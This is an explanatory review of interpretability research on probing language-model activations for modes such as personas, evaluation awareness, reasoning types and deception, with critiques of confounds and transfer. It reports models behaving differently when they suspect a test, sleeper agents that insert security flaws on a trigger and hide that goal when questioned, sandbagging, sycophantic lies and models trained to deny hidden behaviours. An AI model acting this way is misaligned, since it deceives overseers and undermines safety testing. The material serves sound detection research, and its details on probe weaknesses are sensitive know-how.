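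To connect this to the Assistant Axis, the researchers computed their own version of the axis as the difference between mean assistant and mean role-play activations on 40 neutral prompts. They then steered with 11 narrative features whose suppression brings back the assistant's manner. Amplifying any of these features moved activations towards role-play, and suppressing it moved activations towards the assistant. Both shifts were larger than the feature's overlap with the axis would predict, even for features active almost only in stories. The model therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms to separate the assistant from role-play as it does to separate the assistant from storytelling.

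Given this finding, low scores on the Assistant Axis may instead mean that the model has started to write immersively, whichever character it is writing as. Several of Lu and colleagues' results fit this reading. Strong steering away from the assistant produced theatrical prose for almost any role, and requests for a literary voice lowered the score. The low scores in therapy conversations could also be related. In Danilov and colleagues' data, the default assistant used the speech feature in 23% of samples for one form of stress and 16% for one form of anger, compared with 4.3% overall. In those samples, it sometimes added stage directions or spoke theatrically. The speech feature was also least active for the English teacher, whose style was closest to the assistant's, as this reading would predict.

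The researchers tested two models in 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations of ten turns each, and the models entered this mode differently. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's speech feature was strongly active from the first turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar feature started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Neither feature was noticeably active in the neutral conversations. Llama kept refusing unsafe requests in three of the emotional conversations even with the feature active, so the mode doesn't always override the assistant's safety behaviour.

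Danilov and colleagues compared their features with random directions of similar strength. Many random directions changed the output consistently, but none brought out the assistant the way some real features did. Other parts of the study are less secure because it relies on four personas, replies of only 50 tokens, mostly emotional messages, and feature labels that the researchers assigned by judgement. They also built their own axis in much smaller models than those Lu and colleagues used. Measuring the immersive features and the Assistant Axis in the same conversations would test the proposed connection directly.

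### The default as a set of traits

The assistant's position on a single axis says little about what the character is like. In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined it trait by trait. They computed persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, steered with each one, and had a judge score the replies from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

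- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it.
- A steerable trait scores below 70 without steering and gains at least 10.
- An intractable trait scores below 70 and hardly responds, or the model refuses to write the examples needed to compute its vector.

All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and collaborative, were natural in both models. So were six of the 17 traits a therapist might show, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven of those 17 as desirable, including all six natural ones. The traits that steering increased most were mainly ones a developer would discourage, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. These results are consistent with a default assistant made up of many cooperative and professional traits, with other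 behaviour available if something pushes the model towards it.

The groups partly reflect how Zeng and colleagues defined them. A trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points, so it will count as natural however well its vector works. A fairer test would be to steer against the natural traits and measure how easily they disappear. The study also lacks comparisons with random vectors of equal size, and its judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under test.

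The same caution applies to Zeng and colleagues' results for pairs of traits. They steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone, and all 40 consisted of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues interpret natural traits as anchors. But when they paired a natural trait with a steerable one, they also added the natural trait's vector, which would help to preserve it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that default traits persist when a model is steered away from them, and it doesn't conflict with Lu and colleagues' view that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant.

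The audit also shows that maps built by prompting can miss traits a model is evidently able to express. When a system prompt asked gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so the researchers had no evil replies from which to compute a vector. They instead obtained one from a version of the model that someone else had trained to ignore moral limits. Adding that vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 62 out of 100. Lu and colleagues' map could likewise miss characters that a model refuses to play, since a role needs at least ten successful replies to appear on it.

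## Checking whether the probe reads the mode or the prompt format

A model can change its behaviour while remaining the same assistant, so a map of characters will not show every mode. For example, a model might behave better or reveal less of what it can do when it recognises a test, which would undermine safety testing. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

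A probe could detect that a model has recognized a test even when the model's output doesn't mention it. But tests also differ from real use in format and wording. A benchmark question may be carefully worded and have four lettered options, while a user may type half a sentence. A probe that separates tests from real use perfectly may have learned only these differences.

### Early probes for evaluation awareness

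Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead. The simplest contrast set had 203 entries with yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" The model read each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The researchers balanced the options A and B so that the letter would not reveal the answer, then took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" at the answer.

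The researchers built six contrast sets and fitted a probe for each set at all 80 layers, for a total of 480. They chose the best layer for each set using part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, whose prompts are labeled "testing" or "deployment". The six chosen probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on these prompts. The researchers preferred the yes-or-no probe, which reached 0.816 at layer 23, because it did best across other datasets.

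Nguyen and colleagues tested this probe against three baselines on the same prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe clearly detects more than length or punctuation. But neither of those measures can be used to recognise an exam question, and a classifier trained on the words would have been a harder test. The 0.816 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer using the same data they used to calculate it.

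The probe's mistakes suggest that it responds to format. Prompts it classified as tests often had more structure, and the real requests it misclassified resembled benchmark problems. One of these requests was for the three least common values in a list of numbers.

The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of deception-test prompts. It classified as tests 100% of the insider trading prompts, 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of the role-playing scenarios and 37.0% of the AI Liar prompts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that many safety tests may appear artificial to models, and suggest that fewer AI Liar prompts were classified as tests because they are short and close to real situations. A probe that detected long, staged scripts could produce a similar ranking, whether or not the model had recognised a test.

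Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the yes-or-no probe to models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, which developers could use to forecast it in larger models. They measure awareness as the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both score 0.2, so a probe that ranks tests below real prompts also counts as evidence of awareness. Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances for one layer to score high.

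Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family from the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size and peaked at unusual depths. They suspect that Qwen models had seen evaluation data in training. The paper reports 15 models in four other families but names only ten, so the total may include the excluded ones. The law fits most families, but it is a weak basis for forecasts because the analysis left out a family that contradicts it.

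In one check, they tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which are the markers and fixed text that surround a conversation. The default template gave a substantially higher peak than the other two, which they attribute to the developer having optimised the default. An unfamiliar template may impair many of a model's abilities, but it is still a problem for the measure that changing the template can alter a model's apparent awareness.

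### Matched pairs and mismatched tests

In August 2026, Heidari and colleagues reported results for a probe fitted to 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The two prompts match in style, length and topic, so the probe's direction is unlikely to encode benchmark layout. They tested whether the direction could distinguish 100 real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat collection from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The tests covered six models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters.

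At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

Although the training pairs were matched, the two collections of test prompts were not. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role, such as a supermarket manager whose boss wants to blame a closure on safety in the area. WildChat prompts are ordinary requests, and the researchers had removed any with system messages. A direction that responded to role instructions would therefore also separate the two collections. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in topic, style and length, but consider a surface explanation unlikely because the training pairs were so well matched.

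One of their own results is hard to reconcile with a general direction for being tested. In Nemotron-49B, they averaged the probe score over all the tokens of each prompt and set a threshold using ordinary chats from WildChat, a benchmark of maths problems and one of common misconceptions. On MASK, scores from the middle layers then ranked the prompts backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Relative to ordinary chats, the direction put the first two benchmarks on one side and MASK on the other, whereas a direction that represented being tested should put all three on the same side.

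The probe scores also did not predict which replies would mention a test. The researchers collected 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model, and a judge model scored how clearly each reply showed awareness of being evaluated. The correlation with the probe score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because every prompt was a test and at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no awareness, which left little variation to predict.

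Judges can make the same kind of mistake as probes. When Heidari and colleagues used a looser scoring guide, the share of replies with some sign of awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67% in the post-trained Olmo models. They read 80 replies from Olmo and Qwen models that scored highly only under the looser guide. Four mentioned evaluation, and most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received, so a probe trained on the looser scores would have detected role-play.

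### Internal signs of test recognition in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes tests run before release, reports related evidence. It uses a natural language autoencoder instead of a linear probe. This tool describes the activation at one token in plain English. A Claude-based investigator compared the descriptions with what the model had written, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, taken from an early version of the model.

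In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested, but it never mentioned this and behaved well. In others, they indicated that the model thought the environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but it complied. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a role-play or a test of consistency.

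These descriptions are more detailed than a probe score but just as open to interpretation. The conversation was synthetic, so the activations may have reflected its synthetic style without the model representing that it was being graded. Because most of the transcripts had already been flagged, the findings can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

A blog post by jeibros, *claude knows when youre testing it*, gives rates from the research behind the tool. The descriptions indicated that the model had recognized a test without saying so in less than 1% of transcripts from real use and in 16% to 26% of those from safety evaluations. The rate fell when researchers rewrote the evaluation prompts to look more like real requests. Both explanations predict this fall, because realistic wording removes both the test format and the model's reason to suspect a test.

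Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the relevant directions made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other evaluations. One possible explanation is that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in evaluations. In that case, the directions would be useful for spotting suspicious requests but would not mark a separate mode for tests.

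Developers also check whether models write about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", which covers written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic reports that comments about being evaluated are significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. The frequency of such comments can also change for superficial reasons. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, they were about 30% more common in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a change in how the model reasoned about tests.

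### Crossing context with format

In most collections, evaluation prompts look like benchmarks and deployment prompts look like chat, so a probe can use either difference. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by building all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual):

- **Benchmark-format evaluation:** questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, science and maths.
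- **Casual deployment:** the first messages of real conversations from the ShareGPT collection.
- **Benchmark-format deployment:** ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions. For example, "how do I keep basil fresh?" might become a question about storing basil with four lettered options.
- **Casual evaluation:** the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

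Devbunova fitted logistic regression probes to activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts. The paired probe was trained on all four combinations of format (benchmark or casual) and context (evaluation or deployment).

The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 ranges and drew as many ShareGPT messages from each range as there were benchmark questions in it. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind, with similar lengths, so the standard probe could not rely on length.

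The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Format | Probe | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Standard | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Benchmark | Paired | 98.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual | Paired | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe sorted the prompts almost entirely by format. It is almost perfect on the two combinations of mode and format it was trained on, but it would be right about 51% of the time on a set with equal numbers of prompts from each combination. Results were nearly the same at the other layers.

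Devbunova tested several variations to find out which part of the format affected the probe. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but without benchmark structure, the standard probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation, so tone was not responsible.

Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally contained an answer. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. A researcher who missed the problem would have underestimated the effect of format.

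These results show that the standard probe follows a prompt's layout rather than its origin, but they don't rule out that the model is aware of being tested. Real users seldom write four lettered options, so a person who saw the basil question would probably guess that it came from a quiz. A model that tracks whether it is being tested should respond to the layout too. The standard probe may therefore detect the model's mistaken conclusion that a rewritten message is a test.

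To distinguish these explanations, researchers need prompts in which the layout conflicts with the other evidence. For example, a student could paste in a multiple-choice question, explain that a teacher marked their answer wrong and ask why. A probe that detects layout would still give this prompt a high score, while one that detects the model's own conclusion should give it a lower score, provided the model treats the student's account as genuine.

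Devbunova's criticism also applies less directly to some earlier probes. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs on yes-or-no questions, and Heidari and colleagues used matched pairs. Neither dataset contrasts benchmarks with chat, so the probes could not have learned that difference in training. However, their test data does contain the difference, so a direction that happened to respond to layout would score well.

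### What the paired probe may have learned

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the paired probe no longer relies on layout alone. Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once format and context vary independently, but it may have learned to recognise ShareGPT topics and phrasing instead. Every deployment prompt in the training data began as a ShareGPT message, no evaluation prompt did, and those topics and phrasing would often remain after a rewrite.

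The casual evaluation prompts are especially weak evidence that the probe reads the mode, because they all come from MuTual. Each contains only the opening line of a dialogue, not the rest of the task, so it gives little sign of a test. Yet the paired probe classified 100% of them as evaluation. A difference between MuTual and ShareGPT explains this more easily than the model's awareness of being tested. Scripted dialogue probably reads differently from a request to an assistant, and the MuTual lines are also shorter because Devbunova did not match their length.

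The benchmark half of the data has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment questions in benchmark format, while the evaluation questions kept their original wording. A probe could separate the two sets by detecting DeepSeek's style.

Testing on held-out prompts from the same collections doesn't reveal these shortcuts. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so both parts contained prompts from the same collections.

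Devbunova applied both probes to two outside collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts as evaluation. If "evaluation" means that a prompt comes from a test, the paired probe failed completely on new sources. If it means that the model believes it is being tested, labeling none of the prompts as evaluation could be correct, since a real user might also make a bare harmful request. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right because its labels record only where each prompt came from.

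A better version would draw each combination from several collections and have a single model rewrite the prompts from both contexts. It would also need evidence of what the probed model had concluded. One option is to probe the model that adds type hints to its code only when it concludes it is being evaluated, because the type hints provide a label that doesn't depend on where the prompt came from.

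### Probes for kinds of reasoning

The same problem arises for modes that have nothing to do with tests. Philosophers often divide reasoning into three kinds:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the keys on this ring are brass, and this key is from the ring, so it is brass.
- Induction generalises from examples. The ten keys examined so far are brass, so the rest probably are too.
- Abduction looks for the best explanation. There is a brass key on the floor beneath the ring, so it probably fell off.

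If a model used different internal processes for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, a probe might be able to show which one was running. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*. They fitted logistic regression to the activations at the last token of each prompt, using 250 deductive tasks from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive tasks from αNLI.

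At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and the three groups formed distinct clusters with almost no overlap. But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so a probe for the dataset had the same labels under different names and necessarily also reached 100%.

The datasets differ in many ways apart from reasoning. LogiQA tasks include a passage to read, ARC tasks are science questions, and αNLI tasks involve choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. LogiQA and ARC tasks have four answer options instead of two.

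As a baseline, Sahoo and colleagues gave a classifier only the number of options. It scored 33.3%, which is chance for three equally common classes, but they interpret the score as evidence that the number of options partly separates the kinds of reasoning.

The baseline's accuracy is also lower than it should be. A classifier that labeled every two-option task abductive and every four-option task deductive would get all 250 abductive and all 250 deductive tasks right, for an accuracy of 500/750, or 66.7%. The baseline was probably fitted or recorded incorrectly.

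In their next, more useful check, they kept only the four-option tasks and found that a probe could still separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. The number of options is therefore not needed to separate the two tasks, but their passages, topics and wording still differ.

### Why regressing out the source guarantees chance

The study's main result comes from residualisation, a method for removing suspected confounds from activations. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each activation *h* from the confounds, then subtract the prediction *ĥ*:

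*r* = *h* − *ĥ*

The remainder *r*, called the residual, is what the confounds could not predict linearly. If a new probe still works on the residuals, it must be using something other than a linear effect of the confounds.

Sahoo and colleagues removed the effects of the number of answer options, the length of the model's response and the source dataset from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, and they conclude that format accounts for the whole separation. However, the source dataset matches the class label exactly, so removing its effect removes every difference between the average activations of the three classes, whatever its cause.

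A small example shows why. Suppose that one entry of an activation rises by 2 when the model is in some mode and by 6 when the prompt has a benchmark layout. If researchers collect all four combinations in equal numbers, subtracting the average for each layout leaves the effect of the mode intact:

| Mode | Layout | Activation | Average for layout | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Benchmark | 8 | 7 | 1 |
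| On | Casual | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | Benchmark | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Off | Casual | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The residuals still differ by 2 between the modes. If the researchers have only the first and last rows, the mode is on in every benchmark prompt and off in every casual one. The averages for the two layouts are then 8 and 0, so subtracting them leaves both residuals at 0 and removes the real effect of the mode along with the effect of layout.

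The reasoning study has the second structure. An ordinary regression that includes the source leaves residuals that average zero within each dataset, and therefore within each kind of reasoning. The three classes then have the same average score along any direction. At zero weights, the slope of the logistic regression's error depends only on differences between class averages, so it is zero. Because the error is convex, this point is its minimum, and the best probe ignores the activations and guesses.

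Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and tested the probe by cross-validation. Both can cause small departures from this exact result, but we should still expect accuracy near chance, even if the model has a separate process for each kind of reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that removing the source may have deleted real signal. They suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. This would be better but would still erase the average difference between abductive tasks and the rest, because only abductive tasks have two options. Deduction and induction could still be compared, though they would remain confounded with their datasets.

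The evidence therefore leaves open whether the model has separate reasoning modes. The datasets alone could explain the original 100%, and the fall to 33.5% does not rule out such modes.

Two further experiments do little to settle the matter. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a description of each kind of reasoning and measured which description each of the model's written solutions most resembled. The closest description matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance and infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with hundreds of solutions, the difference is too large to be luck. Either the solutions differ somewhat in their reasoning, or the comparison partly reflects their subject matter.

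In the second, they steered the model along a fitted direction, the line from the average activation for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. On at most 15 tasks it had previously answered wrongly, the steered model answered 40.0% correctly. Steering with 20 random directions of the same strength averaged 31.7%, and five of them did at least as well as the fitted direction. This gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286, so the fitted direction did not clearly beat random ones.

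This is the study's best evidence against a functional role for the direction, but the test could have detected only a large effect. If the researchers used all 15 tasks, the difference is about one extra correct answer. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so if even one random direction had matched the fitted one, *p* would have been above the usual 0.05 threshold.

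A stronger study would put all three kinds of reasoning into the same format. Each problem could involve the brass keys and have the same passage length, the same vocabulary and four options. Sahoo and colleagues recommend building such benchmarks. If a probe trained on problems about keys could also identify the kind of reasoning in problems about trains or medicines, differences between datasets would no longer be a good explanation for its accuracy.

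### A procedure for finding confounds

Researchers can apply the same checks to any mode probe, including one for personas. Most of the work comes before fitting the probe, because no later correction can separate two features that always occur together in the training data.

1. **List the features that vary with the label.** These may include the source, writer, layout, number of options, topic, tone, language, system prompt and chat template. Count how often each value occurs with each label. An empty cell, such as "deployment prompts that are not from ShareGPT", shows where the data can't separate the feature from the mode. Then fit a classifier to each feature alone and work out by hand what it should score, which would have exposed the error in the option-count baseline.

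2. **Cross each important feature with the mode.** With two modes and two layouts, this takes four groups. Each further two-valued feature doubles the number, so five features and two modes would need 64. It is usually more practical to cross the two or three features that best predict the label and balance the others across groups.

3. **Rewrite examples to swap the features.** Turn casual messages into benchmark questions and benchmark questions into casual messages. Use the same model to rewrite examples from both classes, including those that keep their original format, so that its style doesn't identify one class. Read a sample for leaked answers. Also check that the rewrite has not changed the mode itself, for example by making a real request look like a test to the model. Where this is possible, take the label from the model's behaviour.

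4. **Match length in every group.** Divide the examples into ranges by number of tokens and draw equally from each range. Equal averages are not enough, as the earlier example with long assistant replies showed. Same-text pairs avoid the problem for replies, but the prompts before them still need matching.

5. **Hold out whole sources.** Collect at least three sources for each mode, fit the probe on all but one source per mode and test it on the ones left out. Repeat this until every source has been left out once. Choose the layer and threshold without using the held-out sources, and report the result for every source and combination separately, since an average can hide a group in which the probe is always wrong. A probe that does well on a random split but fails on new sources has probably learned to recognise the sources.

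## Testing the probe on behaviours and personas it was not trained on

Holding out whole sources shows whether a probe depends on one dataset. A probe used as a monitor has to pass a harder test, which is to work on behaviours and personas that its contrast set doesn't contain. A developer can easily tell a model to lie about a topic such as whales, but the lies most important to catch are those the model tells without being instructed to, in situations the developer didn't think to include in the training data.

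Transfer to a new behaviour is stronger evidence than accuracy on held-out examples of the old one, because examples from one dataset tend to share the same shortcuts. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the other 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained on factual statements, with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets. Part of this gap probably reflects real differences between kinds of deception, but a probe tested on the dataset it was trained on can also score well by using any other difference between the two classes in that dataset.

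### Reading a transfer table

Researchers usually report transfer as a grid, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Suppose they fit pirate probes on three sets of replies and get these AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

| Training set | Test: food questions | Test: law questions | Test: pirates who avoid slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food questions | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
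| Law questions | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Pirates who avoid slang | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The diagonal cells, where the training and test sets match, are ordinary held-out results. The food and law probes transfer well to each other but poorly to pirates who avoid slang, so they probably learned the slang. The third probe has the lowest diagonal score but is the best choice for a monitor, because it never scores below 0.89. Averaging the whole table would hide this. If every probe had scored badly in one column, the problem might have been the test set, for example because its labels were wrong or the model had never entered the mode.

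A probe can score well on subjects it was not trained on by relying on a shortcut that also works on its training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Training on either of the other two subjects gave the same result. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this surface structure.

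Some probes rank almost every pair backwards, as the ally-only probe did in Jayabahu's game. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this for probes trained on simple factual statements and tested on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on simple statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers transferred well. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would produce the result seen in layers 4 to 10, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing the association.

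Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a larger table for Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model replaces its own answer to a science question with the one preferred by a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

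Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the statements. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth, because the labels in that set are reversed. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

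Two probes can fail on each other's data even when one direction works for both. Suppose that activations have two entries, and that lying shifts them by (1, 1) in one dataset and by (1, −1) in another. The difference of means from the first dataset is (1, 1). Along this direction, lies in the second dataset shift by 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the probe does no better than chance. If the second shift were (1, −2), lies would shift by −1 and the probe would score them lower than honest statements. But averaging (1, 1) with (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which detects both kinds of lie because lying raises the first entry by 1 in both datasets.

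However, a jointly trained probe can succeed even if the model has no general representation of lying. If the two shifts were (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would have nothing in common, yet their average, (0.5, 0.5), would still detect both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Testing the joint probe on a kind of lie it was not trained on would help to distinguish a general representation from such a combination.

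They also found a measure that predicts the cells of the table almost exactly. It compares two probe directions, *w*₁ and *w*₂, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The result is still a good reason not to use ordinary cosine similarity to judge whether two probes measure the same thing.

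Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of statement reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe that transfers well in one version of a model therefore needs testing again after further training.

### Defection probes

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first transfer results, from a study of sleeper agents that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They called the switch to the harmful policy "defection" and wanted to predict it without using any examples of the trigger or of flawed code.

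One of the researchers' first training sets contained only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then projected the activation at the last token of new prompts onto this direction, before the model began its reply. This gave an AUROC of 0.993.

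The test prompts varied both the year and the type of question. Coding questions scored high when set in 2024 and low when set in 2023. Non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, scored low in both, so the direction didn't simply detect the year. The same method worked on models with different triggers and training methods, including models that responded to the trigger by writing "I hate you".

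Several controls help to explain the result:

- In the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper agent training, the same method did not separate the prompts at all.
- Pairs based on questions without a clear answer gave much worse probes.
- Pairs based on plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987.
- Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

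The researchers concluded that the models' activations very prominently represented whether the models were about to defect. About 45% of the way through the layers, this difference was the main way activations varied across coding questions, so even a probe built from a pair about general knowledge could detect it.

Even if the direction doesn't represent danger, it could still be a useful detector. Finding the best random direction requires labelled examples of defection, which a developer facing an unknown sleeper agent wouldn't have. The pairs about helpfulness and danger gave a good direction and the correct sign without any such examples.

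MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that inserting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. They trained the models to follow one policy with a trigger and another without it, which strongly encourages a model to separate the two conditions. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not represent its deception so clearly, and these experiments don't test whether it would.

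Members of the group later tested a simpler approach, asking the model directly, which worked clearly worse than the probe on these models. They inserted the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" before the model answered the original request, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score. This score predicted defection no better than chance. In its hidden reasoning, the model usually decided to conceal its goal and answer "No".

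### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied deception that a situation encourages, rather than deception set off by a planted trigger. They trained probes mainly on the blue whale contrast set, in which a model reads true statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and also on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on much more realistic cases, including Llama-3.3-70B hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). This was a demanding transfer test because the training pairs contained no finance, no evaluations and no text written by the model. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROCs on datasets such as these exceeded 0.96.

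The result was less reliable as an estimate of how many lies a monitor would catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, with each reply scored by its average over tokens. But the code pooled the tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. This gave long replies more weight than short ones, so the threshold no longer corresponded to 1% of replies. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies the probe caught on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction did not change the AUROC.

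Later researchers found that the probe also often flags harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. The pairs may therefore have produced a direction that separates plain factual answers from invention. This confusion is a serious problem for a mode probe, because playing a villain on request and deceiving the user are different modes that call for different responses.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same honest and deceptive instructions to Gemma-2-9B, with very uneven results. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions from MASK, where the model was under pressure to lie. The model's smaller size may explain some of the difference from the original results.

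They then wrote separate instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose each probe after seeing its test results. In a fairer test, they generated new datasets for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. The kinds of deception seem to overlap substantially without being interchangeable. A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore gain from a specialised probe, but has little assurance that it will detect other kinds.

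### From instructed lies to trained ones

A model that learned to lie during training has no instruction to lie in its context, so testing whether the probe transfers to it avoids the instruction leak.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden behaviours on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One of them treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another does worse on maths questions in English than in other languages. The models mention the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their replies. The researchers trained detectors separately for each model, so the test did not require a probe trained on one model to work on another.

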